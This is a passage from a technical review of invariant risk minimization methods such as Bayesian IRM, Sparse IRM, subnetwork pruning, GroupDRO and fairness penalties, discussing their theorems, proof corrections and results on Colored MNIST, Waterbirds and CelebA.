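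Proposition 2 in the paper states that if the extractor uses no spurious features, $q^e$ converges to $q$ and the penalty converges to zero as the number of examples grows. The proof relies on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which a posterior becomes approximately Gaussian and concentrates on the true parameter value as data accumulate. Lin and colleagues add that an extractor that does use spurious features will incur a penalty, but the proposition does not show that this penalty stays positive, and for an interpolating network it need not.

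The proof of the statement for invariant features also wrongly treats both posteriors as centred on the true parameter. In a sample, each is centred on its own best estimate, and the two estimates differ by order $1/\sqrt{n_e}$. The resulting difference in log likelihood shrinks per example, but not when summed over all $n_e$ examples.

Full posteriors have an advantage that the one-step version loses. Each environment's best classifier fits some of that environment's sampling noise, so for two large environments of equal size, the InvRat gap at an invariant rule averages 1/4 per classifier weight, summed over an environment's examples. Compared with the shared posterior, a full posterior for one environment also has a centre that fits that environment better, which lowers the loss by 1/4. But it uses half as much data and is therefore wider, which raises the loss by 1/4. The two effects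 cancel, so the average penalty is zero. The one-step version gives both posteriors the same width, so nothing offsets the sampling noise in the gradient.

### Results on small data sets and larger networks

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, BIRM held up much better than the three earlier penalties when the Colored MNIST training set shrank. The table's last column gives the share of the gap between ERM and the oracle that BIRM closed.

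| Training images | BIRM test accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 69.97% | 96% |
| 20,000 | 67.02% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 66.40% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 60.01% | 90% |

BIRM led REx by less than a point with 50,000 images and by 27 points with 5,000, where REx closed only 27% of the gap. Network width also mattered less. With 10,000 images, BIRM's accuracy fell from 67.4% at a width of 64 to 63.5% at a width of 1,024.

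With 10,000 training images, BIRM had a training accuracy of 66.67% and a test accuracy of 66.40%. It misclassified about a third of its training images, more than the quarter whose labels contradict the digit, so it had not memorized the training set. The IRMv1 network had a training accuracy of 86.4% on the same data, and Lin and colleagues found that ordinary regularization did not bring its test accuracy close to BIRM's. During BIRM training, the non-invariant indicator fell towards zero at the same pace as the penalty.

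These measurements fit the view that trivial solutions exist but training with BIRM does not reach them. However, the runs lasted 1,500 steps, and a longer run or a less regularized network might behave differently.

With ResNet-18, BIRM reached 78.1% accuracy on ColoredObject, compared with 73.5% for the best earlier penalty, and 59.3% on CifarMnist, compared with 52.3%. It closed 80% of the gap between ERM and the oracle on ColoredObject but only 45% on CifarMnist, the harder problem.

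Lin and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time, on Colored MNIST with 20,000 images. Accuracy was 67.02% with the one-step approximation and 67.32% with the full variational problem. Using independent noise lowered accuracy to 63.86%. Without any distributions, it was 57.26%, about the same as InvRat's 57.25%, as expected, since the penalty is then the InvRat gap. Most of the gain therefore comes from averaging over classifiers. However, noise helps regularize many kinds of networks, and the experiment does not show whether it works here by making the penalty more sensitive to spurious features or by making memorization harder.

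Estimating a distribution over classifiers is not enough by itself. An earlier method that does this and also matches the outputs of same-label examples from different environments scored 43% to 52% on Colored MNIST. Lin and colleagues attribute this to label noise, which makes the method match examples whose true classes differ.

The regression results are harder to interpret. BIRM's test error rose from 1.82 with 5,000 examples to 3.86 with 500, while IRMv1's rose from 2.15 to 13.75. But the target has a variance of 3, so always predicting zero would give an error of 3.0, which beats BIRM with 1,000 examples (3.17) or 500. Smoothing does not change the penalty for the squared loss, so something else must explain the improvement over IRMv1. One possible explanation is that the noise term $s^2\langle f^2 \rangle$ penalizes large outputs, which could shrink the weights on the spurious inputs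 and so reduce the test error.

Training with BIRM took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for the three-layer network and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18, where the classifier is a small part of the model. At test time, the network uses a single classifier, so BIRM adds no computation.

### Independent tests and later Bayesian methods

Two later evaluations found much smaller gains. The 2025 rows in the table come from *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, which used ResNet-18 throughout. The 2024 rows come from Yoshida and Naganuma. Rotated MNIST contains digits turned by different angles. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and VLCS combines photographs from four collections. The environments in these three datasets differ in style or source and have no planted spurious feature like the colour in Colored MNIST.

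| Evaluation | Test | ERM | IRMv1 | BIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Colored MNIST | 30.9% | 64.7% | 66.5% |
| 2025 | Colored FashionMNIST | 28.4% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| 2025 | PACS | 76.7% | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| 2025 | VLCS | 57.7% | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| 2024 | Rotated MNIST | 88.3% | 89.7% | 87.6% |
| 2024 | PACS | 73.8% | 76.9% | 67.2% |
| 2024 | VLCS | 70.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

BIRM beat IRMv1 by 1.8 and 1.2 points on the two coloured tests, which agrees with the small lead that Lin and colleagues found with the full Colored MNIST training set. Neither evaluation reduced the number of training images, so neither covers the setting where BIRM's advantage was largest. BIRM's results on PACS and VLCS are mixed. Averaged over the 2024 tests, it scored 75.0%, below both ERM (77.4%) and IRMv1 (78.1%).

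The test conditions limit what the accuracies can show. The 2025 evaluation used data from the test environment, which a practitioner would not have, to set up the coloured tests. Yoshida and Naganuma wanted to compare calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so they stopped training at a threshold they had picked to make the methods' test accuracies similar. Kotaro Yoshida is an author of both papers.

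The calibration results bear more directly on invariance, because a model with invariant features should be overconfident or underconfident to the same degree in every environment. Yoshida and Naganuma measured how much the calibration error varied between environments. BIRM's variance was lower than ERM's on VLCS (12.8 against 18.0) but higher on PACS (45.8 against 19.9). Averaged over the three tests, the variance was 20.2 for BIRM, 31.1 for IRMv1 and 13.4 for ERM, so by this measure BIRM was more invariant than IRMv1 but less invariant than ordinary training.

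The 2025 evaluation also added its own modified penalty to BIRM, which raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 66.5% to 69.0%. In the last 50 epochs of training, plain BIRM's test accuracy stayed nearly constant while its IRMv1 penalty on the training data fluctuated.

Other Bayesian work addresses different versions of the problem. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) uses variational Bayesian inference to extend IRM to environments that arrive one after another, where existing methods, including those designed for continual learning, failed to find the invariant features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* starts from a fixed list of input features and infers a posterior distribution over which of them are invariant. BIRM instead models uncertainty about the weights of a classifier on learned features.

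## Limiting the number of weights or features

BIRM adds noise only to the classifier, so a network can still memorize its training labels in the feature extractor. Another group of remedies limits how much the model can fit. In the linear model of Zhou and colleagues, the trivial solution appears once there are more features than training examples, so the obvious step is to use fewer features than examples.

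### How low the cap has to be

A linear model limited to $K$ features generally cannot exactly fit $N > K$ training examples with noisy labels. Its training risk under the squared loss therefore stays positive, so the invariance penalties can be nonzero.

For classification with random labels, the cap has to be below $N/2$, not just below $N$, because the model only needs the right sign for each example. By a classical counting result, $K$ generic features can separate $N$ randomly labelled examples about half the time when $K = N/2$, and almost always when $K$ is clearly larger. On separable data, the cross-entropy and the invariance penalties computed from it tend to zero as the outputs grow.

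The limit must be lower if the model can choose its features. With 2,000 examples, a single random feature explains on average 0.05% of the variance of the labels, while the best of a million random features explains about 1.2%. A model that picks $K$ features out of $d$ candidates can therefore fit much more noise than one with $K$ fixed features, by a factor that grows with $\ln d$. The number of examples has to be large compared with $K \ln d$, not just $K$.

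A cap can also change which separator training finds. In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) consider features that take the values 1 and −1. One invariant feature always equals the label, and many spurious features each equal the label most of the time. With 100 spurious features that are right 80% of the time, a classifier that weights them all equally has an average margin of 6 after dividing by its weight norm, and about 3 on the hardest of 1,000 examples. The invariant feature alone has a margin of 1, so training that favours large margins leads to the spurious features. If the classifier may use only two features, it must include the invariant one, because two spurious features that are each wrong a fifth of the time cannot classify every example correctly.

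### Pruning after training

Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a method for neural networks, Modular Risk Minimization (MRM). It builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that a large network contains a small subnetwork that performs just as well when trained alone from the same initial weights. MRM has three stages.

1. Train the full network with ERM from initial weights $w_0$.
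2. Freeze the trained weights and learn a score for each one on the same training data. The scores determine how likely each weight is to stay, and a penalty on their sum pushes weights out.
3. Keep the weights with positive scores, reset them to their values in $w_0$, fix all the others at zero and train again.

The second and third stages can use the IRM, REx or GroupDRO loss instead of the ordinary loss. Zhang and colleagues tested all four losses on a ten-class Colored MNIST without label noise. Colour always matches the digit in the first training environment, matches it in at least 90% of the images in the second, and is random in the test set.

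| Training loss | Full network, training | Full network, test | Subnetwork, training | Subnetwork, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.1% | 57.8% | 98.9% | 73.0% |
| IRM | 98.2% | 59.3% | 98.8% | 70.9% |
| REx | 98.9% | 75.6% | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| GroupDRO | 99.0% | 78.3% | 99.4% | 85.5% |

Pruning raised test accuracy by 6 to 15 points with every loss function, and the subnetworks were also slightly more accurate on the training data than the full networks. The IRM penalty barely improved on ERM in the full network, and the IRM subnetwork did worse than the ERM subnetwork.

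The choice of weights mattered more than their number. Random subnetworks with as many weights as a good subnetwork stayed below 60% accuracy, about the level of ERM, and a good subnetwork lost its advantage when Zhang and colleagues gave it new initial weights. They also found that networks trained with ERM, which rely on colour, contain subnetworks that classify digits well. Finding these subnetworks required images with random colours, which a practitioner would not have.

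Without label noise, digit shape predicts every label in this training set correctly and colour does not, so a search for a small subnetwork that predicts well can find shape without any invariance penalty. In the original Colored MNIST, colour is the better predictor in training, so the same kind of search would tend to favour colour.

MRM also depends on what the network learns in the first stage, because a subnetwork can only keep features that the trained network contains. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) tested MRM on images made of two rows, one of which was spurious but predicted the label perfectly in training. The network completely ignored the other row, and the subnetworks that MRM found were no better than guessing once the spurious row was random.

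### Random masks under a cap during training

Zhou and colleagues make the same objection to MRM for overparameterized models. In their linear model, dense training can end with a predictor that uses only spurious and random features. Pruning then permanently discards the invariant features, because the third stage doesn't change which weights were kept. Their method, Sparse IRM, caps the number of weights from the start and can change which ones it keeps during training.

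Each weight of the feature extractor gets a mask entry $m_i$, which is 1 if the weight is active and 0 if it is not. The problem is

$$\min_{v, \Phi, m} L(v, m \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_i \in \{0, 1\}, \quad \sum_i m_i \le K,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss plus an invariance penalty, $v$ is the classifier and $m \circ \Phi$ is the extractor with the inactive weights set to zero. Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore let each entry be 1 with probability $s_i$, train the probabilities, and cap their sum at $K$. The cap then limits the expected number of active weights.

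Each training step draws a batch from every environment and a random soft mask

$$\tilde m_i = \sigma\!\left( \frac{\ln \frac{s_i}{1 - s_i} + g_i - g_i'}{\tau} \right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $g_i$ and $g_i'$ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. The formula is differentiable in $s_i$, and a low temperature pushes the values towards 0 or 1. The step updates the weights and the probabilities and then projects the probabilities back under the cap. At the end, one draw from the learned probabilities fixes the mask.

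Zhou and colleagues set $K$ to half the weights. Since all the probabilities start equal, the first projection lowers each to about one half. At that value and with $\tau = 1$, its starting value, the formula multiplies each weight by a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. So Sparse IRM also trains with a lot of noise, but unlike BIRM it adds the noise to the extractor.

### The theorem for linear models

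Zhou and colleagues support the method with a theorem about their linear model, where the mask selects features. If the cap equals the number of invariant features, $K = d_{inv}$, and each environment has

$$n > Q_1 + Q_2 \ln(d/\delta)$$

examples, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$\hat L(\Phi_{inv}) < \hat L(\Phi) \quad \text{for every other mask } \Phi \text{ that selects at most } K \text{ features.}$$

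Here $d$ is the total number of features, and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ depend on the problem but not on $d$. The theorem uses the InvRat form of the penalty. It assumes that each invariant feature explains a minimum amount of the label's variance. It also assumes that the noise in each spurious feature differs in strength between the two environments, because otherwise the feature could not be identified as spurious.

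The smallest possible case shows what the cap and the penalty each do. The label is one invariant feature of variance 2 plus noise of variance 1. The spurious feature is the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first environment and 1.0 in the second. The model may keep only one of the two features. The table gives values for unlimited data, summed over the two environments.

| Feature kept | Risk | Penalty | Total without the penalty | Total with $\lambda = 100$ |
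|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Spurious | 1.03 | 0.054 | 1.03 | 6.41 |
| Random | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sparsity alone does not help, because without the penalty the model keeps the spurious feature. The penalty rejects the spurious feature once $\lambda$ exceeds about 18, but it does not reject the random feature, whose best weight is zero in both environments. The sparsity limit excludes the random feature, because it would take the only place from a feature that predicts the label. The proof covers the same two cases. A mask with a spurious feature incurs a penalty larger than the noise in the labels, and a mask with a random feature has to leave out an invariant one.

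The second half of this argument needs the cap $K$ to equal the number of invariant features, $d_{inv}$. If the cap is one higher, the model can keep every invariant feature and add a random one. With enough random features, one will lower the objective on the sample by chance. Zhou and colleagues set $K = d_{inv}$ for the theorem and report that their algorithm is not sensitive to $K$ in experiments.

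The constants are also impractically large. $Q_2$ contains the term $3(32\lambda + 16)^2$, multiplied by $K$ and by a factor that is at least 2 when the label noise has variance 1. In the theorem, $\lambda$ is chosen to suit the problem, but at $\lambda = 10^4$, the value used in all of the paper's experiments, the bound would require more than $10^{11}$ examples per environment. The bound is only a sufficient condition and is probably very loose, but it cannot explain results on 20,000 images.

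### Results of Sparse IRM

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on Colored MNIST in networks of different widths. In the table, MRM and Sparse IRM use the IRMv1 penalty, and sparse ERM uses the same masking procedure without any penalty.

| Width | Sparse ERM, 50,000 images | MRM, 50,000 | Sparse IRM, 50,000 | Oracle, 50,000 | MRM, 20,000 | Sparse IRM, 20,000 | Oracle, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
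| 64 | 15.03% | 62.02% | 63.49% | 72.62% | 60.69% | 64.66% | 66.89% |
| 160 | 20.22% | 68.33% | 69.95% | 72.94% | 65.00% | 65.91% | 67.26% |
| 390 | 23.42% | 69.22% | 72.48% | 73.01% | 65.52% | 67.92% | 69.97% |
| 640 | 23.51% | 69.32% | 73.61% | 74.52% | 53.58% | 68.54% | 71.62% |

At a width of 640 with 50,000 images, IRMv1 without a mask scores 60.21% and ERM scores 22.57%. Sparse ERM gains only one point over ERM, so the masks are useful only together with the penalty. Sparse IRM closes 98% of the gap between ERM and the oracle. With 20,000 images, IRMv1 falls to 36.80%, while Sparse IRM still closes 93% of the gap and MRM closes 61%. Unlike IRMv1, Sparse IRM improves steadily with width at both sample sizes. The masks also help REx, raising its score from 47.43% to 70.45% at a width of 640 with 20,000 images.

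Training accuracy on Full Colored MNIST, the ten-class version with noisy labels, supports the view that Sparse IRM memorized little. At a width of 640 with 50,000 images, Sparse IRM reached 79.2% training accuracy, close to the oracle's 79.7%, while MRM reached 90.0%, about the same as IRMv1. Test accuracy was 69.5% for Sparse IRM, 57.5% for IRMv1 and 55.9% for MRM, so MRM, which prunes after training, did slightly worse than IRMv1, which does not prune.

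Zhou and colleagues also applied their colour probe, which was right 89% of the time for IRMv1, to the pruned and masked networks of width 640. It was right 83% of the time for MRM but only 50% for Sparse IRM, no better than guessing. The failed probe is more informative than the successful ones, because a classifier cannot use information that its features do not contain. Sparse IRM's test accuracy of 73.61%, just under the 75% limit for a shape rule, also suggests that its classifier does not use colour.

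On the two harder tests, with a ResNet-18, the gains were less even.

| Test | Oracle | ERM | Sparse ERM | IRMv1 | MRM | Sparse IRM | BIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredObject | 87.9% | 51.6% | 54.4% | 72.5% | 58.4% | 87.4% | 78.1% |
| CifarMnist | 83.7% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.3% | 56.7% | 63.9% | 59.3% |

On ColoredObject, Sparse IRM almost matches the oracle, while MRM does much worse than unpruned IRMv1. The result is specific to the IRMv1 penalty, because the masks reach 80.3% with REx. On CifarMnist, Sparse IRM closes 55% of the gap between ERM and the oracle, compared with 45% for BIRM.

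The comparison with BIRM is weaker than it looks in the table. The CifarMnist figures for BIRM, IRMv1, ERM and the oracle are identical to those in the BIRM paper, which shares two authors with this one. BIRM's ColoredObject score is also identical, but the other ColoredObject baselines are 1 to 3 points higher than in the BIRM paper. BIRM's ColoredObject score evidently comes from a slightly different set-up, which could account for part of the 9-point lead over it.

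### A corrected proof and a cap on the last layer

Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found that the proof of the Sparse IRM theorem is wrong. The proof confuses empirical and population quantities when it bounds how far the best classifier on the sample is from the best classifier on unlimited data, for a given set of features.

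The original bound is valid when the chosen features are the right ones and the remaining error is pure noise, but the theorem also has to cover wrong sets of features. With a wrong set, the remaining error includes the part of the label that the missing features explain. That part varies with the chosen features, which adds a term that the original proof omits. Du and Banerjee also reject the proof's claim that a classifier's excess sample error equals its squared distance from the best classifier. Under the squared loss, that equality is exact for any set of features, so the missing term is the substantial part of their objection.

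The corrected theorem reaches the same conclusion. With an InvRat penalty and a cap of $d_{inv}$ features, the invariant features have the lowest objective on the sample if each environment has at least

$$n \ \ge\ O\!\left( \mathrm{poly}(d_{inv}) \, \log \frac{|\mathcal{E}|\, d}{\delta} \right)$$

examples, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of training environments. The requirement still grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. To obtain a bound that does not hide further dependence on $d$, Du and Banerjee also changed the data model. Every spurious feature in the original model is a full-strength copy of the label, so the size of an input grows with the number of such features. The new model gives each feature its own scale, which also lets some spurious features be more closely related to the label than others.

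Other work on linear regression supports the general idea without relying on either proof. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) combines an invariance penalty with a penalty on the number of features and proves that the resulting estimator selects the right variables even when there are many candidates.

A search over all sets of features is hopeless in practice. Choosing 10 features out of 512 already allows about $3 \times 10^{20}$ sets. Du and Banerjee therefore replace the search with iterative hard thresholding, which repeats one simple step:

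$$v^{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}_s\big( v^t - \eta\, \nabla \hat L(v^t) \big).$$

After each gradient step on the IRMv1 objective, the operation $\mathrm{proj}_s$ keeps the $s$ last-layer weights in $v$ with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later gradient step makes it large enough.

Their third theorem covers this algorithm. The cap $s$ may be a constant multiple of $d_{inv}$, so it does not have to match the number of invariant features exactly. If there are enough examples, the distance between the learned weights and the best invariant ones is at most of the order of

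$$\lambda_{\max}^2 \sqrt{\frac{d_{inv} \log d}{n}} + \frac{\sigma_{inv}}{\kappa_s}.$$

The first term shrinks as the data grow, but the second depends only on constants of the problem, not on $n$. So even with unlimited data, the theorem as stated guarantees only that the result is near the invariant classifier. Some limit of this kind is unsurprising, because deciding whether two environments share any non-trivial invariant predictor is NP-hard even for linear models. A fast method therefore needs favourable assumptions about the data.

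Du and Banerjee tested the method against IRMv1 with the masks of Zhou and colleagues. They used a ResNet-18 on MNIST-CIFAR, their version of CifarMnist, and a small network of width 390 on the ten-class Colored MNIST.

| Method | MNIST-CIFAR, test | Ten-class Colored MNIST, training | Ten-class Colored MNIST, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 77.85% | 73.06% | 71.36% |
| ERM | 44.93% | 90.00% | 28.32% |
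| Sparse ERM | 44.82% | 87.17% | 29.15% |
| IRMv1 | 52.86% | 70.77% | 58.88% |
| IRMv1 with masks | 57.30% | 92.20% | 65.16% |
| IRMv1 with hard thresholding | 62.44% | 80.83% | 63.03% |

Hard thresholding beat the masks by 5 points on MNIST-CIFAR but trailed them by 2 points on the digits. It added 4% to ERM's training time on MNIST-CIFAR, while the masks added 23%. Sparse ERM again did no better than ERM, so an independent group has confirmed that sparsity helps only when combined with the penalty. The masks also beat IRMv1 on both tests, but their gain on MNIST-CIFAR was 4 points, compared with the 13 points Zhou and colleagues had reported on nearly the same problem.

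Du and Banerjee kept 88% of the weights in all the sparse methods to make the comparison fair, while Zhou and colleagues kept 50%. The looser 88% cap may have put the masks at a disadvantage. Du and Banerjee report that small changes in $s$ made little difference to their own method.

### Fewer features in the theorems, fewer weights in the networks

The theorems cap the number of features at the number of invariant ones or a small multiple of it, but the experiments remove at most half of the weights. A network of width 640 has about 660,000 weights in its extractor, so Sparse IRM leaves about 330,000 active, which is more than six per image in the larger training set and sixteen per image in the smaller one. The two-layer construction that can reproduce any set of labels needs only about 100,000 parameters for 50,000 images. By this count, a masked network still has enough weights to reach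 the trivial solution.

An unmasked network of width 390 has about 306,000 parameters, roughly as many as the masked network of width 640 has active weights. With 20,000 images, IRMv1 scores 47.28% in the narrow network and Sparse IRM scores 68.54% in the wide one, a difference of 21 points that the number of active weights cannot explain. Sparse IRM learns which weights to keep, and it trains under heavy random noise, which may make it hard to memorize individual images. The experiments do not separate these two effects. Running IRMv1 with a fixed random mask of the same density, and again with random masks but no cap, would help separate them. Zhang and colleagues tested fixed random masks, but on data without label noise.

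The ten-class results of Du and Banerjee make it doubtful that masks work only by preventing memorization. Their masked network reached 92.20% accuracy in training, 19 points above the oracle and far more than digit shape allows, so it must have fitted either colour or noise. It still scored 65.16% at test, the best result apart from the oracle. Plain IRMv1 had the lowest training accuracy, 70.77%, but scored only 58.88% at test. When Zhou and colleagues removed half the weights from a network of the same width, it reached 78.4% in training and 68.9% at test. A tight cap therefore seems to limit memorization, but a loose one can improve test accuracy without limiting memorization much.

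Du and Banerjee make a related criticism of Sparse IRM, that masking an extractor's weights does not select features because the last layer stays dense and uses every output. Their own method applies the cap to the last layer, as in the theory. In a deep network, however, the features are learned too. An extractor with over ten million weights can memorize the training labels and output them as a single feature, which any cap on the last layer would allow. The theorem treats the features as given, so it fits best when the extractor is frozen, for example when it comes from a pretrained model. Du and Banerjee present this use as an advantage, since it requires no change to how the extractor was trained.

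It is also unclear how much selection takes place when 88% of the last layer's weights are kept. On MNIST-CIFAR, the absolute values of these weights summed to 9.1 with hard thresholding and 18.7 with plain IRMv1. Deleting the smallest 12% of the weights would lower this sum by less than 12%, so thresholding must have changed how the whole layer trained.

A cap on features can work as the theorems describe only if invariant and spurious information are in separate features. In the Gaussian model of Wald and colleagues, both directions are random and spread over all the inputs, so no selection of inputs keeps one without the other. The same is true of the raw pixels in Colored MNIST. The 392 inputs are two grids of 14 by 14 pixels, one for red and one for green, and each digit appears in only one of them. Removing the red grid would partly hide colour, but it would also make every red digit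 unreadable. To ignore colour, a network has to learn to treat the two grids alike, and a mask can remove units that respond to one colour only in the later layers. The probe did not find colour in Sparse IRM networks, which suggests that they did learn this, although the linear theorem does not explain how.

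## Stopping short of a perfect fit, or applying the penalty to held-out data

If a perfect fit to the training data disables invariance penalties, preventing that fit should restore them. BIRM and Sparse IRM change the method to achieve this, but ordinary regularization is easier to try. Lin and colleagues tested it on IRMv1 with 10,000 Colored MNIST images, varying the weight decay and stopping some runs early.

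| Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 95.21% | 21.84% |
| 0.001 (default) | No | 86.39% | 35.60% |
| 0.001 | Yes | 84.20% | 41.92% |
| 0.01 | No | 65.29% | 49.78% |
| 0.01 | Yes | 63.61% | 50.69% |
| 0.1 | No | 50.47% | 50.44% |

Test accuracy rises as the training fit gets worse, which is what the diagnosis predicts. Without weight decay, the network fits 95% of its training labels and scores 21.84% at test, close to the 18.20% that ERM reaches on the same amount of data. But accuracy stops improving at about 50%, which is no better than guessing, while BIRM reaches 66.40% and the oracle 66.99%.

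With a weight decay of 0.1, the network does no better than guessing, even on its training data. With 0.01, its training accuracy is about 65%, below that of the shape rule (75%) and the colour rule (85%), so it had learned neither rule properly. Weight decay shrinks the weights used to read digits as well as those used to memorize labels. The penalty may add to the problem. When all margins are equal, it is small only if they are near zero or large, and weight decay rules out large margins. Lin and colleagues varied the weight decay by factors of ten, so a finer search might find a better value.

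### Weighted losses and worst-group training

The zero-loss argument also covers methods without an invariance penalty, such as loss reweighting and GroupDRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied to large networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Both methods require the group of every training example, where a group is a combination of label and spurious attribute. The Waterbirds dataset has four groups, because each image shows a waterbird or a landbird against water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Success is usually measured by worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

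Writing $\hat{R}_g$ for the average training loss in group $g$ and $w_g$ for a fixed positive weight, reweighting and GroupDRO minimize

$$\sum_g w_g \hat{R}_g(f) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_g \hat{R}_g(f)$$

respectively. A model with zero loss on every training example has $\hat{R}_g = 0$ in every group, so it minimizes both objectives, whatever the weights, and it minimizes the ERM objective too. A nearly perfect fit has almost the same effect. If the average loss is $\varepsilon$ and group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data, the loss in that group is at most $\varepsilon / p_g$. For the smallest Waterbirds group this is about $86\,\varepsilon$, so the worst-group loss vanishes along with the average loss.

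A sharper result holds for linear models, and Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues used it in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). Logistic regression on separable data approaches the same largest-margin classifier however the examples are weighted. Once an example's margin $m$ is large, its loss is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight $c$ changes this to $e^{-(m - \ln c)}$, which is equivalent to reducing the margin by $\ln c$. Weighting by inverse group size gives an image from the smallest Waterbirds group about 62 times the weight of one from the largest, equivalent to a reduction of 4.1. Margins grow without limit during training, so this fixed difference eventually stops mattering. But they grow slowly, and the weights can influence a model for a long time.

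### What strong regularization changed

In the 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with ERM and with GroupDRO on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. After training with standard settings, they raised the penalty on the squared weights from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. In separate runs, they stopped training after a few epochs. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

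| Dataset | Regularization | ERM, training | GroupDRO, training | ERM, test | GroupDRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
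| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9% | 99.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, every model fits its worst training group almost perfectly. GroupDRO does about as well as ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI, but it leads by 17 points on Waterbirds, where the sampling error is about 2 points. Sagawa and colleagues nonetheless conclude that GroupDRO brings no improvement in this regime. The two objectives have the same minimum, but training runs of finite length can still end at different models.

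ERM and GroupDRO give different results once regularization stops the model from fitting every example. ERM then lowers the average loss at the expense of the rare groups, so its worst-group accuracy falls on both image datasets, while GroupDRO's rises by 8 to 47 points. Regularization helps here only when combined with an objective that protects small groups, just as sparsity helped only when combined with an invariance penalty.

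With the strong weight penalty on Waterbirds, GroupDRO helped even though the model classified 97.5% of its worst training group correctly. The weight penalty limits the size of the outputs, so the loss stays above zero even on correctly classified examples. This probably leaves enough difference between the groups' losses for the objective to act on.

These gains are much larger than those of IRMv1 under weight decay, but the tasks also differ. GroupDRO is given the spurious attribute of every training example, and nobody deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels in these datasets. On MultiNLI, however, only early stopping helped, and a stronger weight penalty gave similar or worse results.

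Models also generalize worse on small groups than on large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant, so that training lowers the loss further in small groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. The adjustment cannot replace regularization, because all models with zero training loss have the same adjusted objective.

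Reweighting can also work when the model does not fit the training data perfectly. After a search over penalty strengths and stopping times, sampling all groups with equal frequency gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for GroupDRO. On MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, slightly below ERM.

Making a model larger has a similar effect to regularizing it weakly. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CelebA with a reweighted loss. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and 25.6% of its worst test group. Wide networks made no training errors, but their worst-group test error was above 60%. On Waterbirds, they used logistic regression on random features computed from a frozen network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, while the best model that fitted all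 the training data had an error of 42.4%. Average test error improved with size in both experiments. A strong weight penalty lowered worst-group error in large models, but a small model still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA.

### Fairness penalties on too few examples

Fairness researchers have met the same problem with MinDiff, a penalty on the difference between a model's outputs for two groups of people. It can be used to equalize the false-negative rate, the share of positive cases that a model misses. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022), MinDiff reduced the gap in this rate on CelebA from 48% to 37% in a network of width 5, but it had a negligible effect on both the gap and the test error in overparameterized networks. One of these networks reached zero training loss after about 20,000 steps.

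An experiment in *FRAPPE* (2023) on the Adult dataset of census records varied the amount of data in the penalty while the ordinary loss covered all the training data. When the penalty covered only the 0.1% of training examples whose group was assumed to be known, the gap between groups in false-positive rates (the share of negative cases that a model wrongly accepts) soon vanished on the training data but kept growing on test data. When group labels were plentiful, the gap was low on both. The model can therefore overfit the penalty's examples even when the ordinary loss has plenty of data.

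### The two-phase algorithm

Wald and colleagues respond to this by applying the invariance requirement to a very small model after the large one has finished fitting. Their algorithm for the linear Gaussian problem has three steps.

1. Split the examples from each environment into two halves.
2. On one half, average the inputs in each environment, each multiplied by its label. This gives one classifier per environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$.
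3. On the other half, choose two numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$, the larger of which has an absolute value of 1, and combine the classifiers into $f(x) = (v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2) \cdot x$. The choice maximizes the sum of $y f(x)$ under the constraint that the average output for examples with label 1 is the same in both environments.

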